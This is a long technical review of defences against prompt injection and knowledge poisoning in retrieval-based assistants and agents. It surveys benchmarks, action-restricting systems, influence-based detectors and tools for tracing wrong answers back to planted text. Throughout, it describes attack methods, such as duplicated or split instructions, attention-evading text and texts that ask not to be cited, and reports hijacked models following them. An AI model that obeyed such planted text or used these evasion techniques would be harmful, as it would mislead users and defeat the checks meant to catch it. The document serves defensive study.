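Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can make an agent take an action. The pump assistant only answers questions, so the attacks in LongPIBench, which are designed to change a review or a summary, are more like the ones it could face. In that benchmark, a fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases on average, while the model gave the attacker's preferred result in 8% of cases without any attack.

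### What defences cost in fidelity to the source

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the model treated the planted text as part of the document or left it out. For many questions this makes no difference, but a translation or an edited document should contain everything in the source. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore the other reviews. A faithful translation includes that instruction. If the model drops it, the translation still reads well and a user is unlikely to notice.

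Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, using a benchmark called SecFid. They inserted harmless questions, or probes, into documents so that each way of handling a probe produced a different output. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the probe asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has executed the probe, one that adds Stanford to the list has processed it as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

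The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, divided among counting, extraction, translation and editing. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't execute the probe, and fidelity is the share in which the model didn't ignore the probe. The researchers tested 48 combinations of model, reasoning setting and defence, and none scored high on both measures. The table shows SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the input.

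| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

Most closed models scored in between. GPT-5.4 reached 74.0% security and 83.2% fidelity, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity. High reasoning settings raised security by 12.6 points on average and hardly changed fidelity.

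The definition of fidelity makes the trade-off look somewhat worse than it is. A case can count towards fidelity even if the probe takes over the answer completely, because the model has not ignored the probe. This raises the undefended models' scores, since they executed about half of the probes. By the stricter measure in the last column, SecAlign made both Llama models more faithful to the source, while DefensiveTokens made the smaller one less faithful. Hermon and colleagues found that, of the cases in which the undefended 8B model had executed the probe, SecAlign turned 54% into correct processing and 37% into omissions. For DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%.

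Training can recover some of the lost text. The researchers continued training the SecAlign 8B model to prefer processing a probe over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, the share of probes processed as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share executed stayed at about 1%. They used only fixed probes, so it is unknown whether the retrained model would resist an adaptive attack as well.

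How much loss is acceptable depends on the application. If p is the probability that a suspicious passage is hostile, dropping it is the better choice when

p > cost of losing a genuine passage / (cost of losing a genuine passage + cost of a hijack)

In the earlier example, a flagged passage had a 0.8% chance of being malicious. Dropping it would make sense only if a hijack would do more than about 120 times as much harm as losing a genuine passage. That could easily be true for an agent that can transfer money, but for an assistant that only answers questions from a pump manual, dropping the passage might remove a safety warning.

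## Checking and restricting the actions a system takes

If a planted service bulletin corrupts the pump assistant's answer, the technician can still compare the answer with the manual. If the assistant can also send email, the same bulletin could make it send the firm's documents to a stranger before anyone notices. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call a harmful answer a content failure and a harmful action an authorization failure. Opening a link can be enough to leak private data, as in the Slack AI flaw, and EchoLeak did not require a click.

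To send an email, a language model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Ordinary software then processes the request, and defenders can program that software to block it, even when planted text caused the model to write it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's output under a variable name, so the planning model can pass that output on without reading it.

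*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a concrete version of this pattern. CaMeL uses only the user's request to determine which tools to call and which data each one receives. It also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

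Other tests found much larger drawbacks. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0%, and the average time per task under attack rose from 11 to 165 seconds. They attribute the drop in completed tasks to CaMeL planning without seeing the data. The 77% result used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which may explain part of the difference.

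### Labelling where data came from

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each piece of data and checks the labels before taking an action. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read the pump manual, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

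Suppose a technician asks the assistant to summarise the P-40 manual and email the summary to Ben, and types Ben's address. The manual includes bulletins from suppliers, so the firm labels it untrusted. In a simple agent with labels, everything the model writes after reading the manual is untrusted too, and the software would refuse to send this harmless email. FIDES can complete the request in five steps:

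1. The planning model requests the manual. The software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model passes the variable to a quarantined model, with an instruction to summarise it. The software stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model requests an email to Ben, with the summary variable as the message.
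4. The software checks the request. The decision to send an email and Ben's address both come from the technician, so they are trusted. The firm's rule allows untrusted text in the message, provided that Ben may read the manual.
5. The software inserts the summary and sends the email.

If a bulletin contains an instruction to send a customer list elsewhere, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only produce text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could still make the summary empty. It could also make the summary give a false torque value. A stricter rule could require the message to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't email any summary of an untrusted manual.

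Some plans have to depend on the text. If the technician wants an email only when the manual mentions a recall, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show that answer to the planning model. An attacker might change the answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent and none on FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded, so hiding text in variables did not stop every attack by itself. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the result shows that the rules work with suitable labels, but not that a firm will label its own documents correctly.

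The rules also block legitimate work. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the basic agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Many of the failures were by design. In the banking tasks, for example, users often asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

### The June 2026 review

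In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce security outside the model. All seven restrict actions, but they differ in how they protect confidential data and in whether a firm can add them to an existing agent. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, a company that is developing defences of this type.

| System | Basis for allowing an action | Protects confidential data | Works with an existing agent |
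|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Separate models for planning and reading | Partly | No |
| CaMeL | Recorded source and permitted readers of each value | Yes | No |
| FIDES | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Yes | No |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | Partly | Yes |
| Conseca | Rules written for each task from trusted information | Partly | No |
| RTBAS | Labels, with language models as screeners | Yes | Partly |
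| FORGE | Logical rules checked when the agent acts | Partly | Yes |

Several risks remain even if these checks work as designed. Someone has to assign the initial labels, and a user who pastes an attacker's text into a request makes that text look trusted. Tasks in which the action must depend on untrusted text are also difficult. CaMeL and RTBAS ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. An attacker may also learn something from which actions the agent takes or whether it reports an error. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in CaMeL itself.

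The review also warns that the published results come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, chosen before the defences existed. Filters and trained models had also looked strong on such tests, but when attackers adapted to twelve of those defences, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has tested checks outside the model as thoroughly, without claiming that these checks will fail in the same way.

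The researchers tested Progent themselves on part of AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A language model writes Progent's rules, so they designed an attack to make that model permit the harmful action. The attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, possibly because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

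This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, since the researchers tried only one handwritten attack on one small model. The warning applies somewhat differently to FIDES, whose fixed rules contain no model for an attacker to manipulate. An attacker would have to exploit a wrong label, an overly permissive rule or an action the rules already permit, and a fixed set of attacks tests few of these.

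### Answers without an action

These defences don't protect the text of an answer. If a planted bulletin changes the P-40's torque from 45 to 60 newton metres and the assistant only reports the figure, there is no tool call to block. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from their aims, as do He and colleagues for AttriGuard. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, and when they corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand, they did not count attacks that changed only text.

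FIDES could in principle help a little, because it also labels the final reply, so the assistant could warn the technician when an answer depends on untrusted text. But if the firm labels its whole document store untrusted, every answer from the store would carry the same warning. Costa and colleagues mention a proposal to make labels more selective by finding the messages that influenced a reply and regenerating the reply from those alone. A reply that didn't need the untrusted bulletin could then keep a trusted label.

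### Using influence to stop an action

Other defences measure influence directly and use it to decide whether an action looks like an attack. CausalArmor, which Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, developed mainly at Google, does this when the agent proposes a sensitive action such as sending a message. It calculates a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each piece of untrusted text, then divides each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action. It flags a text S if

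score(S) > score(user's request) − τ

where the operator chooses the margin τ. Suppose the proposed email call has 20 tokens. Removing the technician's request lowers the call's log-probability by 12, and removing the manual lowers it by 3. The scores are 0.60 and 0.15, so with τ = 0 the email goes ahead. If a planted bulletin had caused the call, the scores might be 0.05 for the request and 0.80 for the bulletin, and CausalArmor would flag the bulletin. Raising τ to 0.5 would make the system more cautious and flag the manual in the harmless case too, because 0.15 is more than 0.10.

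Another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. The software also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, which may repeat the attacker's instruction. It then lets the agent choose again rather than blocking the action outright. A smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the scores, so the agent can be a closed model.

CausalArmor reduced the success rate of three kinds of AgentDojo attack against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7–32% to about 0.5%. Kim and colleagues also tested it against an attacking model that could read the conversation and alter a shop's database. That attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. But CausalArmor also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 92.8% to 86.6%.

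Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an instruction over several texts so that none scores highly. Planting the same instruction twice could also work in theory, because leave-one-out scores miss duplicated text.

AttriGuard needs no probabilities. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same history but a rewritten version of the outside text. The rewriting turns data structures into prose and commands into reports. "Stop the pump", for example, becomes "The text states that the pump should be stopped." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons for acting. AttriGuard then compares the two runs:

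- If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
- If the second run makes an identical call, the call goes ahead.
- If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

Only the comparison uses the rewritten text, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, but 62% when it worked from the rewritten text alone.

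In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard stopped all four kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo. They then gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25 to 82% against the other defences they tested. Every successful attack made the agent open a particular website, which the planted text presented as a source of further information. An assistant that can open links might treat visiting such a site as a reasonable part of almost any research task.

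A third system, AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests the agent after a tool returns text. It runs the agent several times with changes to the user's request, the returned text or both, but doesn't carry out any of the agent's actions. It also follows the results over several steps, because planted text may take effect only later. If the text seems to be controlling the agent, AgentSentry removes the suspicious parts and lets the task continue.

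The AgentSentry paper tests all three systems on GPT-4o and reports worse results for the two rivals than those originally reported. All figures below come from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4–0.6% | 54%, 56% |
| CausalArmor | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12.2% | 78%, 71% |
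| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 58%, 67% |
| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 78%, 73% |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0% | 78%, 76% |

The models and attacks differ between studies, and each group reports the best results for its own system. According to their developers, CausalArmor made ordinary tasks take 1.3 times as long with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and AttriGuard made tasks under attack take 2.8 times as long. In the same test as AttriGuard, CaMeL made tasks take about 14 times as long.

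### Influence and permission

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues objected in *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026) that an action can depend heavily on retrieved text and still be exactly what the user wanted. Suppose the technician asks the assistant to email Ben but doesn't give his address, so the assistant looks it up in the staff directory. The address then depends on the directory, but the technician chose the recipient.

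The researchers built 24 cases of this kind, covering bank transfers, emails, calendar entries and Slack invitations. Each case had two versions with the same action. In one, the user supplied a necessary detail, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. The researchers scored both versions with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, subtracting the influence of untrusted text from the influence of the user's request. A lower score makes the action look more like the result of an attack.

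Moving the detail from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. An unauthorised action, such as a transfer to a different person, lowered it by a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The measure therefore responds to attacks, but on average it responded more strongly to a harmless lookup. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When the researchers set the threshold to avoid all false alarms, the measure caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

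AttriGuard also had trouble separating authorised from unauthorised actions. In 240 trials of each, it blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its language-model judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but more than half of those calls never reached the judge because the second run had produced an identical call.

The results were better when Ahad and colleagues ran agents from start to finish on 14 tasks with planted text that contradicted the user. AttriGuard reduced the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. The share that achieved what the user had authorised rose from 54% to 67%, though this increase could be chance. The researchers had expected that share to fall. The agent went on to do the right thing in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but it did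 not recover in any of the 9 cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised one.

The objection is strongest against using an influence score alone to forbid an action. CausalArmor instead uses the score to decide which text to clean, and the cleaned text should still contain Ben's address. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CausalArmor intervened in 58% of ordinary tasks, but the completion rate fell by only 7 percentage points. Many of its false alarms may therefore slow a task without stopping it.

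He and his colleagues had already discussed part of the problem in their AttriGuard paper. They argue that in legitimate work, outside text provides facts and the user's request provides the reason to act, so weakening commands in that text shouldn't disrupt a simple lookup. They concede that the method becomes less reliable as users delegate more decisions to outside text, and that it can't verify whether the text is genuine. For long tasks with many false alarms, they suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged action instead of blocking it.

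Ahad and colleagues recommend checking permission separately from influence, which FIDES does through its labels. If the firm labels the staff directory trusted, the assistant can use Ben's address from it, however strongly the directory influences the email. If the address comes from an untrusted supplier's bulletin, the email is blocked by any rule that requires a trusted recipient, even if the address is correct.

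## Tracing a wrong answer back to planted text

Suppose a planted bulletin gets past all these defences, and the assistant tells a technician to tighten the P-40's casing bolts to 60 newton metres. The technician checks a printed manual, finds 45 and reports the mistake. Someone at the firm has to find the passages that caused the error, or the next technician will get the same answer.

Researchers call this task context traceback. It starts from an answer that someone already knows is wrong and measures which passages made that answer more likely, so it can find false statements as well as injected instructions. A filter, by contrast, looks for signs of an attack before anyone has seen an answer. The report of a wrong answer may come from a user, a fact-checking program, a filter or a developer testing the system.

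The influence measures described earlier can all trace a wrong answer back to planted text in principle, but the more accurate ones are slow on long contexts. Attackers also often plant several copies of a text, and leave-one-out scores work badly in that case.

### TracLLM's group search

Shapley values cope with both duplicates and combinations of passages, but they require a great many runs of the model. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, cut the number of runs by scoring groups of passages first. With 64 passages and four to find, the search works like this:

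1. The software divides the passages into eight groups of eight and scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer.
2. It keeps the four groups with the highest scores and discards the other 32 passages.
3. It halves each remaining group, which makes eight groups of four, then scores them and again keeps the best four.
4. It repeats this with groups of two and finally with single passages. The four best passages are the result.

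The search takes 32 scores, eight in each of four rounds, while scoring every passage would take 64. Each round also uses half as much text as the one before, so with the same number of random orders per Shapley value, the model reads roughly a quarter as much text as it would to score every passage. The saving grows with the length of the context. For 40,000 words, the researchers estimated that ordinary Shapley scoring would take 18 times as long as TracLLM.

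An early round could discard a planted passage along with its harmless neighbours. The researchers prove that this can't happen in two idealised cases, one in which any single planted passage is enough to produce the wrong answer and one in which the model needs all of them. In both cases, a group without planted passages has a Shapley value of zero and a group with one has a positive value, so the search keeps every planted passage as long as it returns at least as many passages as the attacker planted. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, but the software estimates them from 20 random orders. Real contexts may also fit neither case, for example if it takes any two of three false bulletins to outweigh the genuine manual.

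TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the gains that go into a Shapley value, because many of the gains are zero. In the earlier example of the M12 bolts, each passage adds 0.8 in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so its full average is 0.4. If the context instead contains five copies of a false figure, a given copy adds 0.8 only when it comes before the other four. If that happens in four of 20 orders, its full average is only 0.16. Averaging just the top four gains gives 0.8 in both cases. With five false texts per question from Natural Questions, this change raised the precision and recall of the Shapley-based search from 0.78 to 0.90.

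Finally, TracLLM runs the search with three kinds of score (single-passage, leave-one-out and Shapley) and gives each passage the highest of its three results. It doubles the leave-one-out scores before comparing them, because they tend to be smaller. No single kind of score was best in every test, and the combination did about as well as the best one, or better.

### Results on long documents

The researchers tested TracLLM mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For prompt injection, they planted the same instruction at five random places in each document and divided the document into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they used PoisonedRAG to plant five false texts per question and gave the model 50 retrieved passages. Every method returned five passages. The table shows one dataset for each attack and includes AttnTrace, a later method that its developers tested on the same data.

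| Method | Instructions (MuSiQue): precision / recall | Time | False statements (HotpotQA): precision / recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation by Llama | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2 s | 0.68 / 0.68 | 1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 s | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 s |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 s | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170 s |
| Single-passage score | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 s | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2 s |
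| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 s | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 s | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 s |

A recall of 0.77 on MuSiQue is close to the limit for a method that returns five passages. An instruction can span two passages, so the figures imply about six planted passages per document, which keeps the method's recall from going much above 0.82.

Leave-one-out did badly because of the duplicates. Scoring each passage on its own matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in a hundredth of the time. Single-passage scoring is well suited to this case because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself.

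They do less well when the attacker plants only one text. Averaged over three datasets, their recall for a single planted instruction was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for TracLLM. For a single false text, it was 0.78 against 0.92.

The difference is much larger when two texts together cause the wrong answer. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, one planted text contained the wrong answer but didn't connect it to the question, and the other contained an instruction to use that answer. Recall on these attacks was 0.14 for single-passage scoring and 0.95 for TracLLM. In a similar test with false statements, the figures were 0.36 and 0.91. Because GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, the researchers had it answer again from each reduced context and measured how many words and phrases the new answer shared with the original.

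The firm will mainly want to know whether removing the traced passages corrects the error. On MuSiQue, with three planted instructions per document, attacks on Llama succeeded 77% of the time, which fell to 3% after Wang and colleagues removed the five passages TracLLM had found. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, removal lowered the success rate of false statements from 39% to 16%. Llama gave the attacker's answer to 9% of those questions even without an attack, so removal undid most but not all of the damage.

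Most of the wrong answers in these tests came from GPT-3.5 and could be very different from the right ones, whereas a false torque might differ from the true one by a single digit. The researchers also wrote ten wrong answers by hand that each differed from the right answer by one word. On these, TracLLM had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.69. These results are encouraging, but ten examples are too few to give reliable rates.

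TracLLM's main drawback is that it is slow. On NarrativeQA, where documents average about 18,000 words, tracing one answer took almost 11 minutes on a server with four data-centre graphics processors. That may be acceptable for investigating a single complaint, but it is too slow for checking every answer.

### Asking the model which passages it used

A far quicker method, self-citation after the fact, is to show a model the question, the passages and the wrong answer, and ask which passages led to that answer. Llama-3.1-8B was poor at this, as the table shows, but GPT-4o was much better. Its precision on false statements was 0.88 on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where TracLLM scored 0.89 and 0.80. GPT-4o did less well on planted instructions, scoring 0.74 on MuSiQue.

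However, the model that chooses the citations also has to read the planted text. When the researchers put a request not to be cited in each false text, GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.50 on Natural Questions and from 0.77 to 0.37 on MS MARCO. When planted instructions also gave the model a misleading passage number to cite, precision on MuSiQue fell from 0.74 to 0.56.

The comparison gives TracLLM's scores only for the original texts, so it doesn't directly show how well TracLLM would work with these additions. There is good reason to expect it to work better, because it measures how the probability of a fixed answer changes instead of asking the model about its sources. A request about citations has no obvious effect on that measurement.

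### AttnTrace

AttnTrace comes from the same group and replaces most of the removals with attention weights. Averaging attention over a whole passage can hide a strong signal in a few tokens. Suppose five of a false bulletin's 100 tokens have an attention weight of 0.02 and the rest have 0.0002. The bulletin's average is about 0.0012, and a harmless passage with a weight of 0.001 on every token would score nearly as high. AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage, so the bulletin scores 0.02 and the harmless passage 0.001.

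A further difficulty is that copies compete for attention. If five planted passages each contain one equally strong token, none of these tokens can get more than a fifth of an attention head's total. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and runs the model on every sample with the same wrong answer. On average, a sample contains two of the five copies, and each can then get up to half of the attention. The final score of passage t is

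score(t) = (1/30) Σ e(t, sample b)

where e is the average of the passage's five highest attention weights in sample b, or 0 if the sample doesn't contain the passage.

The formula itself adds some noise because it divides by 30 for every passage, although some passages appear by chance in more samples than others. A passage in 15 samples scores 25% higher than an otherwise equal one in 12. In the researchers' tests, results improved with more samples and then levelled off.

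On HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached a precision and recall of 0.95 in 8 seconds, while TracLLM reached 0.80 in 135 seconds. On planted instructions, AttnTrace was also about 15 to 20 times as fast, but hardly more accurate. With Qwen-2-7B as the answering model, its precision on MuSiQue was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for TracLLM. On attacks that need two texts, AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM, with a recall of 0.98 for instructions and 0.99 for false statements. It can do this without testing combinations of passages because each token of the answer draws on all the passages in the sample.

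Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on a research paper of 18,350 words that contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the paper and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace then took 36 seconds to rank the paper's passages by their influence on the review, and it ranked the passage with the instruction first. The test covered only one paper, and the instruction was blunt.

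Context traceback can also help a filter before anyone knows that an answer is wrong. DataSentinel, which flagged every harmless research paper in LongPIBench, also flagged every harmless document in a test on MuSiQue. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged no more than 6% of the harmless documents, but it now missed up to 21% of the successful attacks, depending on their type. The same change helped Attention Tracker, which flagged fewer harmless documents and missed fewer attacks. Its miss rate for the simplest attack fell from 64% to 21%.

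A firm using AttnTrace this way would have to trace every answer, which would add 10 to 20 seconds each time. With enough hardware, it could shorten the delay by processing the 30 samples in parallel, since each takes about a second or less.

An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write planted text that produces the wrong answer while drawing little of the model's attention. The researchers searched automatically for such text. The resulting texts produced the wrong answer for 94 to 98% of 50 questions, but AttnTrace ranked the planted passage first every time. This is good evidence that AttnTrace can withstand such attacks, with two reservations. The search minimised the average attention over the whole planted text, not over the five strongest tokens that AttnTrace uses. Each context also contained only ten genuine passages, which makes the planted one easier to find.

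### RAGOrigin and the rest of the document store

TracLLM and AttnTrace examine only the passages the model received. An attacker may have planted more texts that ranked just below the top five. If the firm deletes only the ones in the context, the others can move up and produce the wrong answer again. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, which extends the investigation to the document store.

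RAGOrigin ranks the texts in the store by similarity to the question and tests them in order, in batches the size of a normal context, for example five texts. For each batch, the model answers the question from those texts alone, and another model checks whether it gives the same wrong answer. RAGOrigin stops once half of the batches tested so far have not produced the wrong answer. If only the first batch produces it, RAGOrigin stops after two batches, or ten texts. If the first three batches produce it and the next three don't, it stops after six batches, or 30 texts.

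It then scores each of these texts on three measures:

- similarity, which is how close the text's vector is to the question's
- relevance, which is how probable a small language model finds the question after reading the text
- influence, which is how probable the same model finds the wrong answer after reading the question and that text alone

RAGOrigin converts each of the three measures to standard deviations above or below the average for the texts it is examining, then takes their mean. A false bulletin with values of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.7 scores 1.1. The genuine torque table might have values of 0.9, 0.7 and −0.4, for a score of 0.4. The genuine table also scores fairly high because two of the three measures are high for any text that fits the question.

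RAGOrigin uses a standard clustering method to divide the scores into a high group and a low group, and reports the high group as planted, so the number of texts it returns can vary. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, it missed almost none of the planted texts from nine attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time. Tracing took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent per question.

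The same paper tests RAGForensics, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. RAGForensics asks a language model whether each retrieved text is responsible for the wrong answer. It was very accurate on the five attacks that plant a specific false answer, but it missed 61 to 80% of the planted texts from Natural Questions on the four attacks that make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues think that instructions in the planted texts misled the judging model, the same weakness GPT-4o showed when it chose its own citations.

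RAGOrigin and RAGForensics both assess texts one at a time, so they have trouble with attacks that depend on several texts together. Wang and colleagues compared them with AttnTrace on an attack that splits an instruction into four parts and scatters them through the document. The table gives precision and recall.

| Method | Repeated instruction (MuSiQue) | False statements (HotpotQA) | Instruction in four parts (MuSiQue) |
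|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.87 |

On ordinary attacks, RAGOrigin matched or slightly exceeded AttnTrace's accuracy and ran about twice as fast. AttnTrace was clearly better only on the split-instruction attack, which was somewhat artificial. Current models resisted that attack so well that the researchers had to remove the user's own instruction when they evaluated it.

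### Finding the exact words

Deleting a whole passage can remove genuine information. If an attacker has added one false row to the pump manual's torque table, the firm will want to delete that row and keep the others.

PromptLocate, by Jia and colleagues, looks for the injected instruction within a text. It relies on a prompt injection detector such as DataSentinel, so it isn't designed to find false statements. Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested PromptLocate on MuSiQue with planted instructions, using documents much longer than the detector was built for. On average it marked about 1,173 tokens, of which only 7% were planted. They suspect that the detector fails because its developers didn't train it on long documents.

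*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method that works on false statements and needs only written answers from the model. During normal use, it saves the exact prompt behind each answer. When someone reports an error, it searches the saved passages for the wrong answer's wording, masks that wording in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, and runs the model again. If the error disappears, the search ends after one extra run.

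If the error remains, the software masks up to five passages, one at a time, to find the one that matters most. It does the same with up to five sentences in that passage, and then with up to 12 shorter phrases. It then repeatedly halves the phrase that matters most, keeping the half whose removal still suppresses the error. If the error depends on several pieces of text, the software can repeat the process up to three times.

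Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on six models with five attacks, comparing the characters it marked with the planted ones. The average F1 was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. RAGOrigin scored only 0.03 to 0.14 on Natural Questions, mostly because it returns whole passages, in which nearly all the characters count as errors. When Cui and Liu adapted it to return short excerpts, it scored 0.38 to 0.82 on the four open models.

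These scores may be weak evidence of how well the masking steps work. RAGCharacter produces two results, the text it found by masking and a separate excerpt for its report. The F1 score uses the excerpt, which the software picks by a simple rule. If the wrong answer appears word for word in the chosen passage, the excerpt is those words. A plain text search for the wrong answer might therefore score nearly as well.

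By default, the method also needs the wrong answer's wording to appear in a passage before it starts searching. Suppose a planted bulletin says that all torques in the manual must be raised by a third. The assistant reads 45 in the genuine table and answers 60, a figure that appears nowhere in the context. RAGCharacter wouldn't investigate this error unless the operator changed the setting.

Many answers in the tests had no match of this kind. On MS MARCO, five of the six models gave an answer that matched none of the planted ones in 25 to 48% of cases. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, mostly declined to answer. On Natural Questions, it declined in 93 to 97% of cases and repeated a planted answer in 3 to 6%, so its tracing results are based on few examples.

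### Assumptions behind the results

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers chose the wrong answer themselves and traced only attacks that produced it. A firm has to discover the error first, and a technician who has never seen the printed manual has no reason to doubt 60 newton metres. RAGOrigin's developers also assume that users report errors honestly. If someone reported a correct answer as wrong, a tracing tool would be most likely to return the genuine passages behind it.

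Even when the answer is wrong, the passages that caused it may not be planted. In the example of the bulletin that raises all torques by a third, the answer depends on the genuine table as much as on the bulletin, and an accurate tool should return both. Errors can also occur without an attack. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. In a test of TracLLM, Llama-3.1-8B was given all 303 comments from that discussion, and TracLLM correctly identified the joke as the main source of the advice. A person still has to decide whether a traced passage is malicious, outdated, misread or a joke.

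Sometimes the wrong figure comes from the model's weights and not from any passage. TracLLM and AttnTrace would still return their top five passages, and RAGOrigin's clustering would still produce a high-scoring group. The TracLLM paper suggests also measuring the probability of the answer without any context. If it is high, the model's own knowledge probably contributed.

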